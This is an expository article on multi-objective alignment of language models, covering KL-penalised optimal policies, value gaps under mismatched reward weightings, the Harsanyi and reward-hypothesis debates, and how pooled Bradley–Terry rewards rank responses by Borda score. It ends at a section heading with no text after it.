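# When aligning a model to a single reward falls short of balancing several objectives

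## What does it mean for a model to be optimal for a weighting of objectives?

Alignment is training that changes which answers a language model tends to give, after its initial training on large amounts of text. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores each answer with a single number, the reward, and adjusts the model until its answers score high on average. But people want answers to be helpful and harmless, and often brief, and improving one of these can make another worse. As Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, users weigh such goals differently, and a developer who builds one model for a whole application also has to choose a balance. Research on multi-objective alignment gives each goal its own reward and studies how much a model loses by being trained on a single number.

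Measuring how far a model falls short requires comparing it with the best possible model for a given balance of goals. Under the penalty that most alignment methods use, this best model and the shortfall of any other model both have exact formulas.

### Policies, rewards and weightings

For the purposes of the theory a model is a *policy*, written π: a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before alignment, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. An *objective* is one thing that people want of a response, such as helpfulness, and a *reward function* r_i(x, y) measures how well a response does on objective i. A *weighting* w is a list of non-negative numbers, one per objective, that add up to one. Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding gives the *weighted sum*,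 also called linear scalarisation:

$$R_w(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

A small example is enough to work through most of the theory by hand. It is adapted from one in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which has four responses and no penalty. Our version has one prompt, such as a question about mixing household chemicals, and three possible responses. Response A answers in full, B refuses, and C explains the safe part and leaves out the rest. The reference policy is uniform, so each response starts with probability 1/3.

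| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At equal weights C is the best response, although it comes top on neither objective. A and B each cancel themselves out.

The weights mean little without the scales of the rewards. If every harmlessness score in the table is multiplied by ten, weights of one half each now favour B, with a weighted sum of 4.5 against 2.75 for C. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) notes the same problem in a method that labels the better of two responses by their weighted sums. Without a common scale, the reward that varies most determines the label. Kim and colleagues note that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, and enters the weights 0.75 and 0.25, may still get behaviour they did not intend.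 A model is therefore optimal only for a weighting of particular reward functions on particular scales.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

Alignment methods rarely maximise the weighted sum alone. They subtract a penalty for straying from the reference policy, and measure the straying with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which for two distributions over responses is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}.$$

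It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so the order of the two policies matters. The quantity to maximise is then

$$J_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's responses, and the divergence is an average over prompts. The number β > 0 is the *penalty strength*. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. (Conventions differ: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, put 1/β in front of the divergence, so in their formulas a larger β lets the model stray further.)

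*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalising a model that moves away from the reference policy. First, a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, so a model that moves too far ends up optimising for inaccurate scores. Second, the penalty keeps the model's answers varied, whereas maximising the reward alone would collapse them onto a single high-scoring answer.

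The optimum follows from a short calculation, which Rafailov and colleagues carry out for a general reward. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Write both parts of the objective as one sum:

$$J_w(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[R_w(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the weighted sum, and dividing by the constant Z that makes the results add up to one:

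$$\pi_w(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_w(y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_w(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R_w(y) = β log(π_w(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this back into the objective and the reference policy cancels, leaving

$$J_w(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w).$$

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The other term is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_w, so π_w is the unique optimum.

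In the example with equal weights and β = 1, the multipliers for responses A, B and C are 1, 1 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. Normalising gives A and B a probability of 0.274 each and C 0.452, a mild tilt towards C, the compromise. At β = 0.1, the multiplier for C becomes e^5 ≈ 148, and its probability rises to 0.987.

Under the optimal policy, the odds of one response against another equal their odds under the reference policy times exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward and β is the penalty strength. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.001, a value also used in some of the paper's training runs. The odds then grow by a factor of about 10^434. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference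 policy can produce. If several tie for the highest reward, they keep their relative probabilities from the reference policy. A response with probability zero under the reference policy keeps probability zero for every weighting and every β.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward acts as evidence, and π_w is the posterior. Under this interpretation, the penalty is part of the definition of the target rather than a safeguard added afterwards.

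Because the exponent is a sum over objectives, π_w also factorises into powers of the optimal models for the separate objectives, which makes it possible to combine separately trained models.

### Measuring how far a model falls short

The same calculation yields more than the optimum. Setting π = π_w gives J_w(π_w) = β log Z, and subtracting the value of any other policy leaves

$$J_w(\pi_w) - J_w(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w).$$

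The left-hand side is the *value gap*, the best achievable penalised value for the weighting minus the value π achieves. The identity is exact and holds for every policy. In the example at β = 1, the reference policy has a value gap of about 0.03. Jia and colleagues prove the underlying equation for a general reward, and Shi and colleagues use a version divided by β to judge how good a policy is.

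The order of the policies inside the divergence determines which mistakes add most to the value gap. Putting probability on responses that are very unlikely under π_w adds a lot. Leaving out some responses that π_w would have produced adds comparatively little. For example, a model that always gives the same response y has a value gap of β log(1/π_w(y)), which is small if π_w heavily favours y. A model can therefore be nearly optimal even if its responses lack variety, and adding variety can move it far from optimal if the new responses are very unlikely under π_w.

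The optimum π_w may not be achievable in practice. The derivation lets π be any distribution over responses, but a real network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent π_w exactly, and training may stop before reaching it. Jia and colleagues stress that the formula describes an idealised target, and that practical algorithms, which rescale rewards and clip their updates, need not optimise for exactly that target. The value gap combines all of these effects with the effect of training on the wrong reward. Isolating the effect of the wrong reward requires comparing two ideal optima, as most of the theorems do.

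For a fixed policy, J_w is the weighted sum of the policy's average rewards minus its penalty. Anyone who has measured a model's average helpfulness, average harmlessness and divergence from the reference policy can therefore compute its J_w for every weighting without generating more text.

### Pareto optimality

*Pareto optimality* is a weaker standard that requires no weighting. One policy *dominates* another if its average reward is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it. The average rewards of all the Pareto optimal policies form the *Pareto front*.

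In the example without the penalty, always giving A is Pareto optimal because nothing else reaches a helpfulness of 1. Always giving B or always giving C is also Pareto optimal. Tossing a coin between A and B is not, because it averages 0 on both objectives while C scores 0.5 on both. A model that alternates between behaving like a helpful specialist and a harmless one therefore does worse on both objectives here than a model that always gives the compromise, C.

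A policy that maximises a weighted sum of objectives is Pareto optimal if every weight is positive, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. Lee and colleagues note that this can fail when a weight is zero, because it may then be possible to improve the model on the ignored objective without doing worse on the others.

With the penalty (β > 0), the closed-form optimum in the example gives both A and B some probability. Moving equal amounts of that probability from A and B to C would raise both average rewards, so every penalised optimum in the example is dominated on rewards alone. At equal weights, the optimum averages 0.23 on each objective when β = 1 and 0.49 when β = 0.1, although 0.5 is possible. The shortfall comes from staying near the reference policy, and the natural fix is to count closeness to that policy as another objective. No policy can then match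 π_w on every reward and on closeness while beating it on any of them. This holds even when some weights are zero, because the penalised maximum is unique.

This would matter little if the objectives agreed. Lee and colleagues sampled responses from a model not yet optimised for either objective and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on about 26% of pairs in both dialogue datasets, far below the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 36% and 38% for humour and helpfulness, and about 44%, close to chance, for the quality and faithfulness of summaries. Some of the conflict may come from the reward models rather than the objectives. On one dialogue dataset, the harmlessness model rewarded refusals of innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. But the other dialogue dataset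 consists of harmful prompts, where refusing is right, and the disagreement there was just as strong.

### Where the rewards come from

So far the reward functions have simply been given. In practice developers usually learn them from comparisons: a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into scores one needs an assumption about how judges choose, and the standard one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that it wins a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as e^r turns this into

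$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The probability that a judge picks one option over another depends only on the difference in their rewards. In the example, a judge of helpfulness would pick A over B with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and A over C with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. Some papers multiply the difference by a *comparison sharpness* κ to account for how reliable the judge is; here κ is 1.

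Developers train a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, then adjusting the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the reward differences unchanged, and therefore the choice probabilities too. Rafailov and colleagues show that this doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant is absorbed into Z. Scale does affect the optimal policy, since doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

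### Three meanings of "a single reward"

When people write that a model was aligned with a single reward, they may mean any of three things.

A "single reward" may mean a reward for one objective. If that objective is helpfulness, the reward doesn't measure harm, so optimizing for it neglects harmlessness. In the example at β = 0.1, the optimum for helpfulness alone gives A 99% of the time and has an average harmlessness of −0.99.

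Balancing several objectives may mean maximizing a weighted sum of their rewards with fixed weights. The model π_w is optimal for those weights by construction, but another user may want different weights. Shi and colleagues criticize methods that merge the rewards before training because each new weighting requires another training run.

Or they may mean a *pooled reward*, which is one reward fitted to a single dataset of comparisons made by different people or by different criteria. Nobody chooses any weights. Halpern and colleagues argue that when judges really disagree, fitting such a reward aggregates preferences rather than merely estimating them, and so settles trade-offs that nobody has stated. A pooled reward can therefore go wrong even for a developer whose intended weighting never changes.

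In the example, a single reward fitted to pooled comparisons already differs slightly from the equal-weight sum. Suppose half the comparisons come from a helpfulness judge and half from a harmlessness judge, each following the Bradley–Terry model. The helpfulness judge picks C over A with probability 0.38 and the harmlessness judge with probability 0.82, so C wins about 60% of the pooled comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry reward that matches this rate puts C only 0.40 above A, while the equal-weight sum puts it 0.5 above. C still ranks above A in this symmetric case, but the resulting policy is the one the equal-weight sum would give with a penalty about a quarter stronger than the developer had set.

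## When is one reward enough, and what is lost when the weighting changes?

A weighted sum of rewards is a single reward, and a model trained perfectly on it is optimal for those weights. So it is wrong to say, without qualification, that a single reward can't represent several objectives.

One reward loses nothing under four conditions:

- The developer knows the weights before training, and they stay the same for everyone who uses the model.
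- The goal is linear in expected rewards. Only a policy's average score on each objective matters, and the averages trade off at constant rates. (This concerns the rewards alone. The KL penalty is a separate term and is not linear.)
- The reward used in training equals the weighted sum, up to a constant for each prompt. A reward fitted to mixed judgements may not.
- Training reaches the optimum, which real training runs may miss.

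Linearity is the most contested of these conditions, and fixed weights are the hardest to square with many people using one model.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The classic argument for linearity comes from welfare economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, state the answer compactly for a finite set of outcomes. A gamble's value to each person i is its expected utility under U_i, and its value to the group is its expected utility under U_G. If any two gambles that give every person the same expected utility also give the group the same expected utility, then U_G is a linear combination of the individual utilities, plus a constant. In alignment, objectives take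 the place of people and responses take the place of outcomes, so a policy is a gamble over responses.

According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, and later authors supplied a variety of others. The result needs only a little linear algebra. Write each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. The difference between two gambles is a vector v whose entries sum to zero, and every vector of that kind is, up to scale, the difference between some two gambles. By assumption, any v that is orthogonal to the all-ones vector and to every U_i is also orthogonal to U_G. This forces U_G into the span of those vectors, so

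$$U_G = b + \sum_i a_i U_i.$$

The philosophical argument depends entirely on the assumption about indifference. Suppose the running example had a fourth response, an off-topic reply that scores 0 on both objectives. Tossing a coin between A and B also averages 0 on both, so the assumption makes the coin toss and the off-topic reply equally good. Someone who prefers a reliably useless model to one that gives dangerous instructions half the time will disagree. A defender of the theorem can answer that A's harmlessness score must then be too high, because a utility in Harsanyi's sense already reflects how much risk a person would accept to avoid an outcome. That answer is coherent, but it requires the reward functions to reflect attitudes to risk in this way, and nothing guarantees that a reward model's scores do.

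The theorem on its own permits negative weights. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* uses the stronger principle that a prospect at least as good as another for everyone is also at least as good overall, which allows the weights to be non-negative. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the unanimity principle still give a rule close to a weighted sum.

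Disagreement about facts causes more trouble. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises how alignment researchers use Harsanyi's theorem, points out that the theorem requires everyone to hold the same beliefs. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) also notes that the theorem fails when the preferences rest on subjective probabilities. How much this matters for a language model depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are responses, the policy fixes their probabilities, so judges have no reason to disagree about them. But if the outcomes are what readers do with a response, two judges who care equally about harm can still disagree about how likely someone is to misuse an answer about household chemicals.

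### The reward hypothesis and its critics

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a parallel debate about the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's conjecture that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences it covers. Four of their axioms are the standard ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern for choices between gambles:

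- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: given a best, a middle and a worst gamble, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

A fifth axiom, about time, specifies how the strength of a preference between two histories changes when the same step is added to the start of both. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they can be reproduced by a reward that depends only on the latest step, with a suitable discount on later rewards. There is also a formal version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

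*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that no reward of this step-by-step kind can express certain tasks. Bowling and colleagues attribute one type of counterexample to a violation of the time axiom. In these tasks, an agent must act differently in two situations but may choose which action to take in which. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the other four axioms are enough. The time axiom therefore matters less for a chatbot, whose reward usually scores a complete response and so can depend on everything in it. It matters more for agents that collect rewards over many steps, particularly if some objectives are more urgent than others.

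Of the remaining axioms, goals with several objectives most obviously violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model whose average harmlessness is at least 0. Always giving B is then better than always giving A, because A breaks the limit. Mixing A half and half with B averages 0 on both objectives, which meets the limit. Mixing B with itself still gives B, whose helpfulness is only −1, so the mixture containing A is better and the order is reversed. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case, and another that violates continuity, to show that constrained goals can fall outside the hypothesis.

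Skalse and Abate draw the opposite lesson from closely related mathematics, treating their result as a limit on what rewards can express. They prove that if one reward ranks all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal, then a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. This extends Harsanyi's theorem to settings with infinitely many possible histories, where his original argument doesn't automatically apply. Except in degenerate cases, no single reward ranks policies correctly for goals such as maximising the worst-scoring objective, putting one objective strictly first, or meeting a threshold. The theorem is compatible both with the view that such goals are irrational, which a supporter of Harsanyi would take, and with a critic's view that they are reasonable and the axioms too strict.

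Whether one reward is enough also depends heavily on whether it must rank *all* policies. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if a reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, the problem is nearly trivial. They require the full ranking because training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. Making one chosen policy optimal is also trivial with a KL penalty. For any policy π that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference policy, the reward β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) makes π the unique optimum. So some single reward always leads to the desired policy, even for a non-linear goal, but that reward need not be a weighted sum of the objectives, and writing it down requires already knowing the desired policy.

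Completeness is also in dispute. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about it. A judge who declines to choose between a faster and a safer manoeuvre may be reporting a real conflict between objectives, though such answers are commonly discarded as noise. If preferences are incomplete, Harsanyi's theorem gives a set of utilitarian rules instead of one, as Danan, Gajdos and Tallon show in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. A developer then has no single correct weighting to train on.

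Drago and colleagues let judges answer "incomparable" and ask what a learner can recover from the answers. Under their model of how judges respond, with utilities linear in known features, the learner cannot fully identify the separate objectives even with unlimited data. With two objectives, it can't tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. The learner can always identify the sum of the objectives, though, and so can recover the optimum for equal weights. Equal weights are special because, in this model, a clear preference depends on the sum.

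*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to a paper by David Silver and others that proposed reward maximisation as a sufficient basis for intelligence. It concedes that a linear weighting turns several rewards into one, but objects that a weighted sum can miss some good trade-offs and can't represent strict priorities. Its third objection, which holds even if every goal is linear, is that an agent that receives only the total learns nothing about its parts, so it has no basis for adapting when the goal changes. If the agent received the rewards separately, it could learn about other goals while following its current one, and switch almost at once when the goal changed.

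### A changed weighting in the running example

Suppose the goal is linear, the rewards are accurate and training is perfect, but the developer trains for one weighting, w, and a user wants another, w′. In the running example, the developer trains for helpfulness alone at β = 0.1, while the user weighs both objectives equally.

The multipliers for A, B and C are e^10, e^−10 and e^5, so the trained model gives A about 99.3% of the time and C about 0.7%. The optimum for the user's weighting gives C about 98.7% of the time. For this user, the best achievable penalised value is 0.39 and the trained model's is −0.10, a gap of about 0.49. Almost all of the gap is lost reward, because the average weighted sum is 0.003 for the trained model and 0.493 for the optimum, while their penalties are nearly equal.

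The reference policy, which has had no alignment training, has a value of 0.17 for this user, so perfect training on an accurate reward has left the user worse off than no training.

Less extreme choices of weights cost much less. The table shows what the equal-weights user loses at β = 0.1 for different training weights.

| Weight on helpfulness in training | Probability of C | Value gap for the equal-weights user |
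|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 95.2% | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 73.1% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 26.9% | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.7% | 0.49 |

A moderate error in the weights causes little loss if the same response still scores highest, but a similar error can cause a large loss if it changes which response scores highest. When helpfulness has weight a, the weighted sum for A is 2a − 1, while C always gets 0.5. A therefore overtakes C at a = 0.75, and most of the loss appears around that point.

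### Two upper bounds on the loss

The loss has simple upper bounds that hold for any number of objectives. Fix a prompt and let Δ be the difference between the two weighted sums,

$$\Delta(y) = R_{w'}(y) - R_w(y),\qquad s = \max_y \Delta(y) - \min_y \Delta(y).$$

Only responses that the reference policy can produce count towards the range s. For a user with weighting w′, the value gap of π_w is at most the smaller of s and s²/(8β).

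For the first bound, note that changing the weighting adds the average of Δ to the value of every policy, so J_w′(π) = J_w(π) + E_π[Δ]. The gap is therefore

$$J_{w'}(\pi_{w'}) - J_{w'}(\pi_w) = \big[J_w(\pi_{w'}) - J_w(\pi_w)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{w'}}[\Delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\Delta].$$

The bracketed term is zero or negative because π_w is the best policy for w. Both averages of Δ lie between its minimum and maximum, so they differ by at most s.

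The second bound uses the exact formula for the value gap, β KL(π_w‖π_w′). Multiplying π_w by exp(Δ/β) and normalising gives π_w′. Substituting this into the divergence gives

$$\text{gap} = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\Delta].$$

Let ψ(t) = log E_{π_w}[e^{tΔ}]. Then ψ(0) = 0, and the slope of ψ at zero is the average of Δ under π_w. The second derivative at t is the variance of Δ under a reweighted version of π_w. Since Δ never strays more than s/2 from the midpoint of its range, this variance is at most s²/4. Taylor's theorem then gives

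$$\psi(1/\beta) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\Delta] + \frac{1}{2\beta^2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{4},$$

and multiplying by β and subtracting the average of Δ leaves s²/(8β). Probability theorists know this step as Hoeffding's lemma. With many prompts, both bounds hold for each prompt separately, so the average gap is at most the average of the bounds.

The bound s²/(8β) is the smaller one when s is below 8β. For two objectives, s is the change in the first weight, ignoring its sign, times the range of r₁ − r₂ over responses. The loss is therefore small in three situations:

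- The weights are close. Halving the change in the weights halves s and cuts s²/(8β) to a quarter.
- The objectives agree, in the sense that r₁ − r₂ is nearly the same for every response. Ranking the responses in the same order is not enough to make s small.
- The penalty is strong. In the example, with training for helpfulness alone and an equal-weights user, s = 2. At β = 10 the bound is 0.05 and the actual gap 0.033. At β = 1 the figures are 0.5 and 0.24.

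At β = 0.1 the bounds are much too pessimistic, allowing losses of 2 and 5 when the actual loss is 0.49. One reason is that response B has the highest Δ and so increases s, although both models give it negligible probability. This problem is likely to be worse for a real language model, because its possible responses include gibberish and a reward model may give some of it extreme scores. The constants in the bounds can't be improved in general. The gap approaches s when the penalty is weak and the training weights slightly favour one response but the user strongly prefers another. It approaches s²/(8β) when the penalty is strong and the reference policy splits its probability equally between two responses.

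The loss can also be small when s is large. If the same response scores strictly highest under both weightings, both optimal policies concentrate on it as β shrinks, and the loss goes to zero however much the scores of the other responses differ.

Neither proof uses the fact that R_w and R_w′ are weighted sums, so the same bounds apply to any two rewards, including a learned reward and the one it should have matched. In the running example, the pooled reward for C was 0.40 higher than for A and B, but the correct difference was 0.5. That makes s about 0.1, so the loss is at most about 0.001 at β = 1 and about 0.01 at β = 0.1.

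### What happens as the penalty weakens

A weaker penalty lets training move the model further toward the chosen weighting, which helps users who share that weighting and can harm everyone else. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a version of both claims. If the goal is fixed and the reward is accurate, training at any penalty strength gives an expected benefit at least as high as the reference policy's. The equal-weights user in the running example shows why this guarantee requires a fixed goal.

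Gans compares a model trained for weighting w with an idealised system that first learns the user's weighting, w′, and then picks the best response for it. He proves that the trained model is strictly worse under w′ once β is small enough, because it puts nearly all its probability on the best response for w, so its reward under w′ approaches the score of that one response. The proof assumes that the reference policy has finitely many possible responses to a prompt, that each weighting has a single best response, and that the best response for w′ scores strictly higher under w′ than the best response for w.

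Taken literally, the result is weaker than it sounds. The idealised system pays no penalty and always gives the single best response, so even a model trained for the right weighting falls short of it at every positive β. What matters is that this shortfall disappears as β goes to zero, while the loss from the wrong weighting does not. The same is true of the value gap, which compares the model with the best *penalised* policy. It tends to

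$$R_{w'}(y^*_{w'}) - R_{w'}(y^*_w),$$

where y* marks the best response for each weighting. In the example the limit is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and at β = 0.1 the gap is already 0.49.

Gans suggests keeping a broadly capable model and applying preferences afterwards, for example by generating several candidate responses and choosing among them with the user's weights. Earlier, the paper gives a similar result for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Under certain conditions on how training responds to its objective, leaving preferences out of training is at least as good for every later decision. But choosing afterwards takes time and computing power, and Gans accepts that building preferences into the model can be better when a system can generate only a few candidates. If developers have to build preferences in while the weights are uncertain, Gans recommends a stronger penalty.

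A strong penalty limits the damage from a wrong weighting mostly by limiting how much training changes the model, so it also reduces the benefit of training on the right weighting. In the running example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lifts the equal-weights user's average reward under the helpfulness model from 0.003 to 0.17, roughly what the reference policy gives. For a model trained on the right weighting, the same change cuts this user's average reward from 0.49 to 0.23.

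*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared a single compromise policy with several policies to choose from, using simulated control tasks rather than language models. In two of the four tasks, one artificial judge preferred a simulated robot to move fast and another preferred it to move slowly and save energy. One method learned a reward for each judge and trained a single policy on the average. The LEMUR method trained six policies with different weights on the judges, and the experimenters scored it for each judge by the policy that served that judge best. LEMUR's set of policies came closest to what LEMUR achieved when given the judges' true rewards, while the single policy made no visible progress on any task.

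The scoring favours a set of policies by design, since a set offers a choice. But a changed weighting can't explain the whole result. A policy that successfully maximises the average of two rewards should at least improve on that average, so returns that stay flat throughout training suggest that the optimisation itself went wrong. One possible reason is that two opposed rewards nearly cancel for most behaviour, as they do for A and B, and leave the algorithm little to learn from.

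## What does a reward fitted to mixed judgements rank highest?

A developer who trains on a weighted sum at least chooses the weights. One who fits a pooled reward also ends up with a weighting, but an accidental one. It depends on how many comparisons each judge supplies, how consistent each judge is, and which responses the judges happen to see. (A "judge" here can be a person or a criterion.)

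When the differences in reward are small, the accidental weights have a simple form. Suppose judge i supplies a share p_i of the comparisons and picks y over z with probability σ(κ_i[r_i(y) − r_i(z)]), where κ_i is that judge's comparison sharpness. Near zero the logistic curve is almost a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4, so y wins a share of about

$$\frac12+\frac14\sum_i p_i\,\kappa_i\,\big[r_i(y)-r_i(z)\big]$$

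of the pooled comparisons. The fitted reward is then close to a weighted sum whose weights are proportional to p_iκ_i. Collecting twice as many helpfulness comparisons doubles the weight of helpfulness relative to harmlessness, and so does using a helpfulness judge who is twice as sharp.

The straight line is a poor approximation when the differences are large, and in general no fixed weights describe the result. The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, does describe it.

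### The Borda theorem

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was or which criterion they applied. They prove that a reward fitted to judgements affected by hidden context ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the average probability that a response is preferred to an alternative.

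Fix a prompt. Let μ be the distribution from which the developer samples responses to compare, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of pooled judgements in which y beats z. The Borda score of y is its chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward that can take any value for each response. If r* minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, then r*(y) > r*(y′) exactly when B(y) > B(y′).

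The proof takes one derivative. Write d = r(y) − r(z). The pair (y, z) contributes −P(y ≻ z) log σ(d) − P(z ≻ y) log σ(−d) to the loss, and the derivative of this with respect to r(y) is σ(d) − P(y ≻ z). At the minimum these derivatives average to zero over z, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z))\big]=B(y).$$

The left-hand side is f(r*(y)), where f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r*(z))]. Because f is the same for every y and strictly increasing, a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

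If some response wins every comparison, its reward grows without limit and the loss has no minimum. Adding a small penalty on large rewards fixes this without affecting the ranking result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, but the theorem still applies. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference policy.

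In the running example, the Borda rule correctly ranks C first, in agreement with the equal-weight sum. If we count a response against itself as a tie, C has a Borda score of 0.57 and A and B have 0.47 each. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove more generally that the fitted order matches the order of average utility if each response's utility varies independently around its average, with the same distribution for every response. Conflicting objectives tend to break this condition because some responses divide the judges much more than others. In the example, A and B divide the judges much more than C, which scores the same on both objectives.

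If judges never make mistakes, a response's Borda score is also its percentile among the sampled responses, averaged over judges. Multiplying one judge's utilities by ten changes none of these percentiles, so the fitted ranking stays the same, although the weighted sum might change completely.

### How a strong preference disappears

Two new responses, D and E, show what the percentiles leave out. The comparison sharpness κ is 10, so judges are fairly reliable.

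| Share of comparisons | Utility of D | Utility of E | Chance that D wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 95.3% |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.005% |
| All | 0.36 (average) | 0.58 (average) | 57.2% |

D wins most comparisons and gets the higher reward, although E has the higher average utility. A fit that uses the correct sharpness puts D ahead by log(0.572/0.428)/10 ≈ 0.029, but E should be ahead by 0.22. A reference policy that gives each response half the time has an average utility of 0.47. As the penalty strength β shrinks, the trained policy concentrates on D and its average utility falls towards 0.36, even though training was meant to raise it.

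This happens because the logistic curve flattens. The 40% group prefers E by 1, which is already enough for E to win practically every comparison in that group. If the group preferred E by 100, the data would look the same. If it preferred E by only 0.5, D's overall share would rise from 57.2% to 57.4%. The majority prefers D by only 0.3, but D still wins nearly all of that group's comparisons. The fit therefore treats the two preferences as almost equally strong and ranks D higher because more people prefer it.

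Less reliable judges would have correctly ranked E above D. At κ = 1, the majority picks D only 57% of the time, while the minority picks E 73% of the time, so E wins about 55% of comparisons overall. The order flips at a sharpness of about 5.3. Inconsistency helps because individual comparisons provide information about strength of preference only through the rate of mistakes, and sharp judges make very few mistakes on either kind of pair.

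Whether the Borda answer is wrong depends on whether average utility is the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where the answer seems wrong. An assistant for college applicants learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. The fitted reward discourages the assistant from mentioning the grants, which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the information. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. Another objection to averaging is that utilities measured for different people may not share a scale. That objection is weaker when the judges are criteria and a developer has deliberately set the scales and weights, because pooling then discards the developer's choice.

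### What comparisons cannot reveal

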